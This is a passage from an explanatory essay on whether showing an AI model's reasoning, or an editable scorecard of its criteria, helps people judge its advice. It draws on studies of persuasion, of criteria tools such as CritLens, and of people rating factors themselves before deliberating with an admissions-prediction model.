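Seeing the third rating improved people's accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 points with long reasoning. Part of that difference arises because reasoning had already helped people modestly in the first half, when they knew no more than the model did. The effects are small, but they suggest that showing reasoning is more useful when the model knows at least as much as the reader, and riskier when the reader knows more.

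The long reasoning was no more persuasive than the brief version, which seems to conflict with the effect of length that Steyvers and colleagues found. This may be because these participants had made their decision before they read anything. If so, trimming the scorecard to three rows wouldn't protect the engineer much.

### Criteria that the reader can change

The argument for showing criteria is that readers can challenge them. The engineer can't check a bare "accept the job", but can see from a scorecard that it has no row for the partner's wishes and that a small change in the weights would put Lisbon ahead. Written reasons can also contain contradictions that alert readers to a wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one wrong explanation claimed that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's people, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for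 the continent. When an answer was wrong, participants were more often right if the explanation contradicted itself in this way than if it was consistent.

*CritLens* (2026) describes a tool for this kind of scrutiny, in which GPT-5.2 drafts criteria and the user compares them with thousands of customer reviews. In a trial with office printers, an expert who had helped design the tool noticed a cluster of complaints about clogged printheads, which none of the model's 15 detailed criteria covered. Adding a criterion for printhead reliability moved the second-ranked printer to first. Another expert, choosing a Paris hotel for a business trip, deleted four criteria, including meeting facilities, because no review mentioned them.

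Visible weights also let readers check mechanically whether the comparisons are consistent. If career matters three times as much as family, and family twice as much as housing, then career should matter six times as much as housing. The model's comparisons were inconsistent by more than the accepted margin in 50 of 117 sets.

These examples show that people can find real gaps in a model's list, but the experts could compare the list with the reviews. The engineer has no such record to check the scorecard against. The study also didn't measure whether anyone chose a better printer or hotel. Eight students tried the tool and rated it highly, and one called its approach "more convincing" than getting results directly from a model. A reader who has edited a scorecard may well trust it more, whether or not the edits improved it.

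*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) compared the decisions of people who received a finished breakdown with those of people who first made their own. The 153 participants judged whether a university had admitted applicants to a graduate programme. One group worked alone. A second group made an overall prediction, then saw a prediction model's estimate and how much each factor, such as grades, had contributed to it. A third group rated every factor themselves before seeing the model's ratings, and could then discuss the differences with a chatbot. The model was right in half of the cases.

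| | Finished breakdown | Own ratings first, then discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong suggestions | 65% | 47% |
| Rejected right suggestions | 29% | 32% |
| Correct decisions | 52% | 60% |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

People who received the finished breakdown were more confident than people who worked alone (6.0 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale), but their decisions were no more accurate. The paper calls this "illusionary confidence".

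People who had rated the factors themselves changed their estimates less after seeing the model's. The typical participant in the discussion group moved 8.5% of the way towards the model's estimate, compared with 54% for the typical participant with a finished breakdown. If the engineer started at 50% for Toronto and the model's estimate was 90%, the engineer would end at about 53% in the discussion group and about 72% with a finished breakdown.

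Such stubbornness is a disadvantage when the adviser is good. The discussion group followed wrong advice 18 percentage points less often, but it also followed right advice about 3 points less often, though the second difference was not significant. If those differences held for other advisers, rating the factors first would improve decisions as long as the advice was right less than about 86% of the time. The experiment can't show which part of the procedure helped, because the discussion group also made its own ratings and spent seven times as long on each decision. Each participant also judged only four applicants.

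The discussions did help 15 of the 48 people in that group notice one serious fault, the model's bias in favour of applicants from the United States and against those from Asia. People given the finished breakdown could also see how much each factor contributed, but they could not question those contributions in a conversation.

The engineer could copy the useful part by scoring both cities before asking for the model's scorecard, then discussing only the rows where the scores differ. This would probably feel less reassuring than reading a finished table. Participants in the discussion group rated their trust in the model at 4.5 out of seven, compared with 5.5 among those given the finished breakdown. The lower trust was an improvement because the model was wrong half the time.
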